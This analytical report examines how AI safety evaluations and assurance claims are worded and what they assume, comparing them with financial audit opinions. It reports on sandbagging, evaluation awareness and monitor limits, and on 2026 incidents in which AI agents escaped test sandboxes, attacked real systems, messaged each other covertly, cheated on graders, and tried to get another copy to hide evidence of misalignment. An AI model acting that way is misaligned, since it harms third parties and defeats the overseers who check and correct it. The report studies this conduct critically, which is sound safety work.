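Because auditors choose from a fixed set of opinion types, people can act on the type without understanding the reason for it. A bank can require a borrower to deliver accounts with an unqualified opinion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it for missing evidence. A bank clerk who knows nothing about stocktaking can tell from the heading that the opinion is not the one required, and managers who expect this have a strong reason to let the auditor into the warehouse. Free-text caveats rarely have this effect because each one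 is different and somebody has to decide whether it matters.

The consequences of not getting a clean opinion also give the client a reason to pressure the auditor. Arthur Andersen could have issued a qualified or adverse opinion on Enron's accounts, but it issued clean ones. And a clean heading is informative only if the client can't narrow what the opinion covers, so it means less on a SOC 2 report than on a set of accounts. Still, the argument for fixed opinion types on safety certificates seems stronger than the argument against them, because readers who skip the caveats may still see a gap stated in the heading.

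### When nobody can list the hazards

Finding that 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were open required a list of hazards. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers of modern AI systems can't start from a complete list. Aircraft engineers can work backwards from an accident to the faults that might cause it, but AI developers find out what a model can do only after training it. New failures may also appear when users prompt the model differently or connect it to other tools. A company that builds its product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

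One adaptation is to claim that the model lacks an ability. If a model can't write working attack code, the author of the safety case doesn't have to list every hospital and bank it might be used to attack. Lee and colleagues point to an existing safety-case template for cyberattacks that takes this approach. This claim also covers hazards nobody has thought of, as long as they depend on the missing ability. But the whole argument then depends on testers having found the best the model can do.

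Authors can also compare the system with whatever people use now. In Lee and colleagues' case study, an AI system helps a government evaluate tenders, so the baseline might be the officials' own scoring. A comparison may be the best evidence available, because often no correct answer exists to check the system against. But Lee and colleagues note that many of these baselines were never formally certified. Showing that the new system is no worse than the old process is reassuring only if somebody knows how bad the old process was, and the new system may also fail in ways that the officials never did.

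The third adaptation is to keep the safety case open after release. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the case after each round of testing, a separate validator for government bodies or accredited third parties, and a registry of approved versions. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, goes further by turning each result into a record that a computer can check. The record contains the property, the measurement, the evidence and the context. For example, it could show that an image classifier kept 85% accuracy under a named attack on a named set of images. A digital fingerprint ties the record to one exact model file. If a required result is missing or too low, the release software blocks the release.

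That gives missing evidence an automatic consequence, much as a bank's loan terms do. Combining the records is the difficult part. Zhao suggests that if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a conservative rule could give the pair the lower score, 0.6. But if the scores are shares of correct answers and the models fail on different inputs, both may be right only 40% of the time, so a system that needs them to agree would score 0.4. Zhao tested the approach with a prototype and one case study, so its value in a real company is still uncertain.

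Even without a full list of the ways a system can fail, testers can estimate how likely they are to find a new one. If they have recorded 500 failures, and ten kinds of failure have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. This formula, a standard one in statistics, is called the Good–Turing estimate. It holds only if testing continues in the same way.

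## What do AI evaluations leave out, and what do they assume?

Nobody can list every way an AI model might fail, but regulators have begun to list the risks they want developers to assess. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists such risks for the most powerful general-purpose models. Researchers can match test questions to these risks and see which risks have no questions.

### Which risks the tests cover

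Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, labelled the 194,955 questions in six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities they test. The Code lists 13 capabilities, meaning things a model can do, and nine propensities, meaning ways it tends to behave. Large developers cite five of the benchmarks in their public reports, and the sixth is Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set written by experts. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. Three language models labelled the same sample, and the researchers used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. A question could have more than one label.

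| Capability or propensity in the Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | More than 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Unreliable performance | About 36,000 |
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
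| Doing AI research | 0 |
| Colluding or clashing with other AI systems | 0 |

The large numbers of questions overstate how well these risks are tested. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and they count only because a wrong answer to a factual question can be classed as a hallucination. About 800 questions are counted under misalignment with human intentions, but most of those test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could get full marks and still act against its user's wishes.

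Prandi and colleagues also grouped the headings under the Code's four main risks. They counted 88% of the questions under harmful manipulation and only 0.4% under loss of control over AI, but the 88% includes every question about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly, so harmful manipulation may be poorly covered too.

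The zeros apply to six public benchmarks, not to everything developers test. The researchers left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, as well as a SecureBio test that their own survey found both OpenAI and Anthropic use. They know that companies commission confidential tests from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that these are not part of any standard, public system of accountability. That seems a fair criticism of what the public can check, but it does not show that nobody had tested for what the benchmarks missed.

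The Code mainly covers catastrophes. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at more ordinary harms: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 sources published afterwards, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result).

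Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers found their material. They searched for third-party papers by topic, so a paper on bias was included because it evaluated bias, while a developer's release report scored zero on every subject it omitted. But the study also compared developers with their own earlier reports. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. In one of ten interviews with developers' staff, someone at a for-profit company explained that the environment had become "a touchy subject".

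These findings are compatible with the 56,000 bias questions in the other study, because a test can exist without developers running it on their models. Nearly all of those questions come from one benchmark, BBQ, and of the five developers Prandi and colleagues surveyed, only OpenAI and Anthropic reported using it.

Outside researchers can fill some gaps by running the bias tests themselves, though they concentrate on popular American and Chinese models. They can't find out how much electricity a training run used or what the data labellers earned unless the developer tells them. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered that labour. Reuel and colleagues measured how much detail people reported, not whether the tests were good, so a detailed account of a bad test could still score 3.

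### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR times human experts on a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI model working on its own succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March, the larger set still had too few long tasks to measure it precisely. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

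Five tasks provide very little information. If a model completed three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on tasks of that length would run from about 15% to 95%. METR runs each task six times, but the extra runs add less information than they appear to, because a model often gets the same result every time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The page now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

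The test can still show that a model does well on day-long tasks, and METR thinks it could distinguish a much more capable model from the current ones. But the test includes no month-long projects, so it cannot show that a model is unable to complete one. METR also cautions against reading too much into success. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear goals that a computer can score, and models do worse when people judge the whole result.

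Some models have no score. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not measured. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't promise to cover every release.

### The tested version and the released product

METR's Mythos figure is for an early version of a preview. Applying it to a later version assumes that the result still holds after the changes, as does relying on Windows 2000's certification after updating the system.

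The difference between a model and the product built on it can be bigger. A product adds standing instructions, filters, monitoring, and software that controls which tools the model can use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models for hacking ability when the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

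That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but it also shows that testing a model in one set-up may tell us little about how it behaves in another. Suppose 3,000 trials inside ChatGPT without a failure show that a model's failure rate there is at most 0.1%. If the model fails 100 times as often without that set-up, its failure rate could be as high as 10% for a company that connects the bare model to its own software.

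Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. The result describes the model's abilities, and a developer needs separate tests to show that the product's safeguards work. A system card can easily mix the two kinds of result, citing a dangerous ability measured in the model without safeguards next to a refusal rate measured in the product.

Release testing also doesn't cover models that are never released. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only, so people outside the company would have had no system card for it.

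### What a clean result takes for granted

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describe how developers typically test for dangerous abilities. Each step depends on an assumption. The developer thinks of ways the model could cause harm, designs safer "proxy" tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model fails, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

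Relying on AI evaluations means assuming complete threat modelling, which requires the developer to have thought of every serious way the model could cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart think this assumption might be justifiable for misuse by people if testers, helped by specialists, had good reason to believe they could find everything an attacker would find. They consider that very hard for state-backed attackers. It is even harder for a model acting on its own, because the model may find a route that no person has considered.

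The 2026 evidence suggests that the plan for a particular test can also omit a well-known threat. In May 2026 METR published a review of internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two months later OpenAI was unprepared for a serious case of the same kind. Anthropic, which had its own incidents, admits that a hacking exercise with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". Both companies ran these tests to learn how dangerous a model might be after release, but the tests themselves proved dangerous.

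Testers who rely on a proxy task assume that a model must be able to do it in order to do the dangerous task. Otherwise, failing the proxy doesn't rule out the danger. A swimming test works as a proxy for crossing a river only if there is no bridge. Testers could justify a proxy for misuse by showing that they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify one for a model acting on its own.

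Many hacking benchmarks measure whether a model can find new and difficult software flaws. In the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models got into real organisations using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A model could therefore fail a test of sophisticated hacking and still do real damage to a poorly protected company.

A model can also pass a proxy test without having the skill. Most of the OpenAI agents involved in the July incident had obtained the correct answer to their exercise by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they got it. A high score would then have been evidence of cheating rather than of skill at the intended task.

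**Adequate elicitation.** Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to try to bring out the most a model can do. If they do it badly, they report their own failure as the model's inability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws on one benchmark. When another team gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

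From this they conclude that a test can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because failure may mean that nobody has yet found the right set-up.

They allow an exception for misuse, where testers need only get more out of the model than any attacker could, even if they don't reach its true limit. Developers can give testers advantages that the public lacks, such as a version without safety training or permission to retrain the model on dangerous tasks. This exception holds only while the model's files stay secure, since an attacker who steals them has the same advantages. It therefore can't apply to models whose files the developer publishes.

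In the OpenAI incident, elicitation happened in a way nobody had planned. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this amplified their abilities well beyond what any one agent might have achieved alone. A test of single agents would therefore have underestimated the group. The agents that mainly drove the incident also used a very large amount of computation to reason about their tasks, so a tester who used less computation might have seen nothing unusual.

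### Forecasting the next model

Developers also use tests to decide whether it is safe to train a more capable model. They look for "precursor" abilities, which are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones and give the developer time to react. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach.

| Assumption | Could a developer justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart? |
|---|---|
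| Testers have considered every threat relevant to the next model | Perhaps for misuse, but not yet; not feasible for models acting on their own |
| The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursors | As difficult as for existing models |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers bring out the precursors fully | As difficult as for existing models |
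| The gap between precursor and danger is long enough to notice | No, since nobody can predict its size |
| Developers track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if they must report honestly |
| The forecasts are accurate | Only with a track record, which did not exist in 2024 |

METR's tests come closest to providing a track record, but METR considers its measurements at the top of the range too weak for precise extrapolation. Forecasts are therefore least certain for the most capable models, where they would be most useful.

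Models tested before the OpenAI incident had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Anyone who took those failures as evidence that the next model would also give up would have been wrong.

The new models themselves also showed early signs. During training on 12 May, an agent left the first message for other agents, two months before the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. At least one team at OpenAI noticed the messages in late May, but the company didn't react in time because the people who later had to respond did not know what that team had seen. Barnett and Thiergart's list assumes that testers will catch a precursor if it appears early enough, but in a large company somebody also has to understand it and tell the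 right people.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify each of their assumptions, and outside experts to review the assumptions and justifications. They would halt development of high-risk systems unless reviewers judged the assumptions very likely to be true. They think several assumptions cannot be justified at present, so their rule would probably stop every leading developer whose case depends on those. Someone who rejects the halt could still support publishing the assumptions. Listing them would take little work, and readers of a system card would learn which conclusions depend on, for example, a proxy task that nobody has checked against a real attack.

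### Why a clean record cannot prove absence

An absence claim is a claim that a system lacks a property, such as a dangerous ability or a hidden objective. The argument against relying on tests for such a claim has four steps:

1. A test records what a model does while somebody is testing it.
2. A model without the property produces a clean record.
3. A model that has the property, but does not show it under test, produces the same clean record.
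4. A clean record therefore supports the absence claim only as far as there is separate reason to think that the model would have shown the property.

The Model H heater could produce a misleading record in the same way if its maker fitted a chip that recognised the laboratory and ran the burner cleanly there.

The argument is sometimes taken to mean that a clean result is worthless, which goes too far. Let D be the chance, before testing, that the model has the property. Let h be the chance that a model with the property would hide it throughout the tests, and m the chance that the tests would miss it even if the model did not hide it. Then:

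> Chance of a clean result if the property is present: q = h + (1 − h) × m
>
> Chance that the property is present after a clean result = D × q ÷ (D × q + 1 − D)

Suppose D is 10%, and compare tests that miss an unhidden property 5% of the time with tests that never miss one.

| Chance that the model would hide the property (h) | Remaining chance that it is present, ordinary tests | Remaining chance, perfect tests |
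|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The main disagreement is about h, the probability that the model hides things, because the strength of a clean test result depends on it. If hiding is very unlikely, a clean result is strong evidence. If hiding is as likely as not, replacing ordinary tests with perfect ones barely helps, and the developer would do better to find out whether the model hides things.

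One defence of a low h is that hiding is itself an ability. The model has to recognise the test, work out what the testers are looking for and underperform convincingly. Weak models can't do all of that, and testers can check for each skill. But saying that a model can't hide is another absence claim, and it needs the same support. The defence is most convincing for models that are clearly too weak to hide, and becomes less convincing as models improve.

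Testers can also retrain a model on examples of the dangerous task, to push it to do its best if it has been deliberately underperforming. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work for known software flaws, where people can supply the examples. But it can't bring out an ability that no human has, because nobody could write the training examples. Another technique is the honeypot, a situation in which the model seems able to misbehave without being caught. If the model misbehaves, the testers have learned something important, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

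**What the 2026 incidents add.** Evaluation awareness usually worries people because a model might behave better when it recognises a test. The incidents at Anthropic showed the opposite danger. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false, and the models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how each model responded to signs that its target was real:

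- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and did not stop on that account. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then talked itself back into the view that everything was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
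- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

These six runs came from three different exercises, so they don't show how often models recognise tests or whether newer models handle the discovery better. Anthropic makes the same point about its hopeful comparison between the models. But the runs make bad behaviour under test harder to interpret. A model that attacks a target because it thinks the target is fake might leave a real one alone, though Opus 4.7's behaviour is a reason not to assume so.

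OpenAI also found that its agents often reasoned about how the scoring program worked. Some went on attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the correct answer because they mistakenly thought the program required more than that. Their behaviour depended on what they inferred about the test, and an ordinary user request would not have prompted the same inference.

**Evidence from inside the model.** All of this came from the models' written reasoning, the text a model generates for itself before it acts. Reading it can help evaluators tell apart two models that behaved the same way, if one of them writes that it is being tested and should be careful. This is probably the best available reply to the argument about absence, and both companies relied on it in their investigations.

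A model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its answer. Somebody also has to read it, and Mythos 5 wrote down both the right conclusion and the wrong one. Before OpenAI searched its old records with an automated monitor, it improved the monitor using what it had learned from the incident. The search therefore provides little evidence of how well the monitor would catch the next, different problem.

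Researchers can search the numbers a model computes while processing text for a pattern that appears when the model treats a prompt as a test. They can then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it does, they have direct evidence that awareness of being tested was affecting the result. If it doesn't, that awareness may have had no effect, or they may have found the wrong pattern or only part of the right one. To calibrate the method, they need known examples of a model hiding something, but a model trained to hide something may not do it the way a future model would. This evidence can therefore lower h, but not to zero.

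### The isolation that failed in 2026

Testers who want to see a model's full hacking ability switch off its safeguards. Anthropic observes that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. Trying to meet the assumption that tests bring out a model's full ability therefore relies on a second assumption, that the environment is isolated.

Isolating a model during testing protects the outside world, stops the model from looking up the answers, and keeps repeated runs independent, as the statistics require. When isolation failed at OpenAI, agents reached real companies, some read published material about their own test, and runs that should have been independent exchanged advice.

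OpenAI assumed that its technical controls would contain the models. That was especially risky in this test, which was meant to measure how good the models were at finding security flaws. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages, so most of the trouble came from them.

The tests were internal, so only OpenAI could check the controls, and it had several chances to do so. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team's repair also wiped the messages, and the company resumed testing.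 By 8 July, the agents were online and exchanging messages again. OpenAI connected its own models to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

At Anthropic, the models could reach the internet without defeating any barrier. An outside firm, Irregular, provided the test environment, which had live internet access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew it was connected. The instructions to the model even said that it had no internet access, as if someone had confirmed this. Checking the connections before the first test would probably have exposed the mistake.

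Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. It checked 141,006 test runs and found six, going back to April, in which a model had broken into a real organisation. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about an 88% chance of including none of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. In one of the exercises, 15 real systems ran malicious software that Mythos 5 had published.

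Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real. IST sees the same underlying behaviour at both companies: a model recognises a problem as it reasons but keeps pursuing its goal. Anthropic's explanation fits most of what happened, but not Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of the behaviour it wants.

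IST also reviewed a case from the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed its test agents to use the internet. One agent created false identities to pressure a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. In every case IST studied, the testers had disabled some safeguards, a route to the internet existed, and nobody was monitoring the agents in real time. The lack of monitoring is the easiest of these to change without weakening the test, because a monitor doesn't make the model less capable.

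Both companies have since changed their procedures. OpenAI locked away the internal model's files, delayed some training, and began building more isolated test environments with tighter internet restrictions. It is also spending more on automated monitoring of models' reasoning, and has promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation and internet access with outside testers. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans to monitor test records continuously and check its suppliers' environments more rigorously, and says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible response to a gap between two companies, since each could have assumed that the other had checked.

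OpenAI (2026) also arranged for METR and Redwood Research to examine how its models had behaved, but this investigation was partial too. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), beSpacific's repost of their account. The agents had left their first message eight weeks before that period. METR believes that a full inquiry into an incident like this could take weeks or months, and that investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases.

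## How do outside evaluators word a conclusion when their testing was partial?

METR and Redwood Research had to write a conclusion after a short investigation at OpenAI. A financial auditor in that position would choose one of the opinion types in ISA 705. AI evaluators have no such list, so they word each conclusion themselves, and readers have to work out how much evidence supports a phrase like "very low risk". METR's reports from August 2025 to September 2026 are useful examples because METR repeatedly had too little evidence, and the kind it lacked varied.

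### Concluding on stated assumptions

In August 2025 METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5, or models like it, could cause a catastrophe in either of two ways. In the first, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise cause AI abilities to grow rapidly. In the second, "rogue replication", AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of people and evade attempts to shut them down. METR found that "further incremental development" was unlikely to lead to either.

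The conclusion depended on the word "incremental", which METR had defined as an improvement no greater than the step from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5, with no meaningful change in the model's design or in what it could access. The conclusion therefore meant only that a small improvement would bring little risk, and it left open whether the next improvement would be small. METR later acknowledged the circularity. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, it instead concluded that OpenAI's models would pose low risk by these routes for the next six months, provided that nobody made an exceptional breakthrough or scaled up computing power unusually fast.

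Both assessments also relied on statements by OpenAI that METR did not check. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI, whose answers made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published each key assumption beside the OpenAI statements that supported it.

| What the conclusion assumed | What OpenAI asserted |
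|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned thinking in its written reasoning |
| The model was not much better than existing models at underperforming on purpose or tampering with evidence | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend for the computing power used in training, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think GPT-5's written reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume |
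| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence, safety work or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and some human oversight applied whenever it touched security-critical functions |
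| 20 hours was a reasonable upper limit for the next six months' time horizons | OpenAI had shared confidential information about this |

Below the table, METR wrote, "We have not independently verified these statements", and added that it assumed they were true. This resembles a carve-out in a SOC 2 report, except that a carved-out supplier may have its own auditor. Nobody outside OpenAI had examined these statements, and readers cannot tell from the last row what OpenAI asserted.

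An assertion can be false without anyone lying. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one OpenAI team knew of a warning sign that other teams did not know about. METR sent its questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 5 November and received the most critical answers on 10 November. Whoever filled in the form could truthfully say they knew of no contradicting evidence even if a colleague had some. METR's table would be more informative if it listed whom OpenAI had asked.

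To check whether the model was underperforming on purpose, METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning. A monitor built on GPT-5 flagged seven of them, and METR's staff judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR called its evidence weak, partly because it expected the model to recognise METR's tasks as tests quite easily. The first row of the table therefore matters a great deal, because reading more transcripts would not have helped much if OpenAI had trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

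The scope was narrow too. METR did not assess whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was aligned, and it left out misuse, persuasion, the effects of widespread use on society, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also dropped the risk of a model generally sabotaging its developer, which it had assessed for GPT-5. METR said it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. The summary limits the finding to "these threat models", but a reader who remembers only that METR found the model low-risk won't know what was excluded.

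### The projection to April 2026

METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, slightly above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. It then estimated the highest figure that OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026:

1. It resampled its data many times, and each time recalculated the model's time horizon and how fast OpenAI's models had improved over the past years.
2. It extended each of these growth rates into the future. It started the clock 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release.
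3. It took the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below.

Extending the trend this way gave 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured figure. METR believed that most other ways of extending it would stay below 20 hours, and argued that even a 20-hour model would be too weak for either route to catastrophe. Part of the argument was that an AI cannot make people ten times faster if reviewing and correcting its code takes them more than a tenth of the original working time. METR also pointed out that agents do worse in ordinary life than on its tasks. For example, models that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine.

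The arithmetic holds only as long as people review the code, and a company in a hurry may stop doing so. The 97.5% figure also assumes that the trend continues. If there was a one-in-20 chance of a break in the trend, and we count every break as a failure, as in the earlier formula for untested assumptions, the chance of exceeding the projection rises from 2.5% to as much as 7.4%. METR stated this assumption clearly but did not estimate how likely it was to hold.

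METR's next evaluation report on an OpenAI model covered GPT-5.6 Sol and came out on 26 June 2026. The projection allowed for 60 days of internal use, so a model released in June is a fair comparison for April. By METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, below the projection's 13 hours 25 minutes. But nobody can tell whether the projection held, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, and under a different scoring rule the model exceeded the projection more than twentyfold.

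### Replacing a failed measurement

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

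| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | What the estimate takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours | The remaining tasks show enough about the discarded ones |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Getting round the task shows the ability to do it |

None of these assumptions is safe. A student who copies an answer may or may not have been able to work it out. Discarding the attempts is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

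Seven months earlier, the choice of how to count cheating had made little difference. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting those runs as successes would have raised the estimate from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. METR listed this among its robustness checks and reasonably took it no further. By June, models had reached the end of the scale where METR has few tasks, so each success or failure there changed the estimate substantially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure in general.

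METR declined to treat any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, together with the long-term trend in AI abilities, led METR to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

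GPT-5.6 Sol's unremarkable scores on OpenAI's benchmarks are useful evidence even if the model also cheated on them. Cheating normally raises a score, so its ability without cheating was probably lower than the scores suggest. This reasoning fails if every recent model gets nearly full marks on those benchmarks, because a much stronger model would then score about the same. METR had to take OpenAI's word for the results, and readers have to take METR's because its summary does not name the benchmarks or give the scores.

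The trend is weaker support because it gives a reasonable starting belief about any new model but no information specific to this one. METR runs its time-horizon test partly to find out whether a new model breaks the trend. If one model in 20 does, and the test gives no usable answer, the chance that this model has broken the trend is still one in 20.

The June conclusion was also narrower. It concerned full automation of research by one model, whereas the November conclusion had covered any tenfold acceleration of AI research, rogue replication, and the following six months. Full automation is such a high bar that METR was probably right, even on thin evidence. An auditor whose main procedure had failed could also use other evidence, but if it came from the client and nobody had checked it, ISA 705 would point towards at least a qualified opinion. METR's summary includes all its caveats,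 but it lacks a heading to show a hurried reader that the main measurement had failed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* shows how quickly such caveats are forgotten. It correctly reports that METR considers none of the estimates reliable, but one of its subheadings reads "Messy data, but Mythos still leads". That ranks GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Mythos Preview, whose own time horizon METR could barely measure.

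METR took some reassurance from the model's cheating because the model misbehaved openly, OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI told METR about them. The reported incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks this suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. The inference is a bit generous, because catching clumsy misbehaviour is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch careful misbehaviour. METR conceded that a future model with a cleaner record might worry it more, since the model might have learned to evade detection, and that checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

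METR's reasoning also did not cover whether anyone would act on a monitoring alarm. The day after METR published this assessment, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in continue, even though the detection that METR had praised had triggered an alarm.

### Reviewing the developer's argument

An evaluator can also start from the developer's written case and assess it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered eight ways this might happen, including backdoors in code, poisoned training data for future models, and copies of the model running inside the company without permission.

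In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR graded the reasoning behind each of 15 Anthropic claims and, for all but one, the information provided. It then stated whether it agreed with each claim. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight claims, but it agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the 15. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

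It is useful for evaluators to grade a developer's reasoning separately from its conclusion. They can then tell readers that a claim is probably true but that the developer has not shown it, whereas an overall grade would blur these two judgments.

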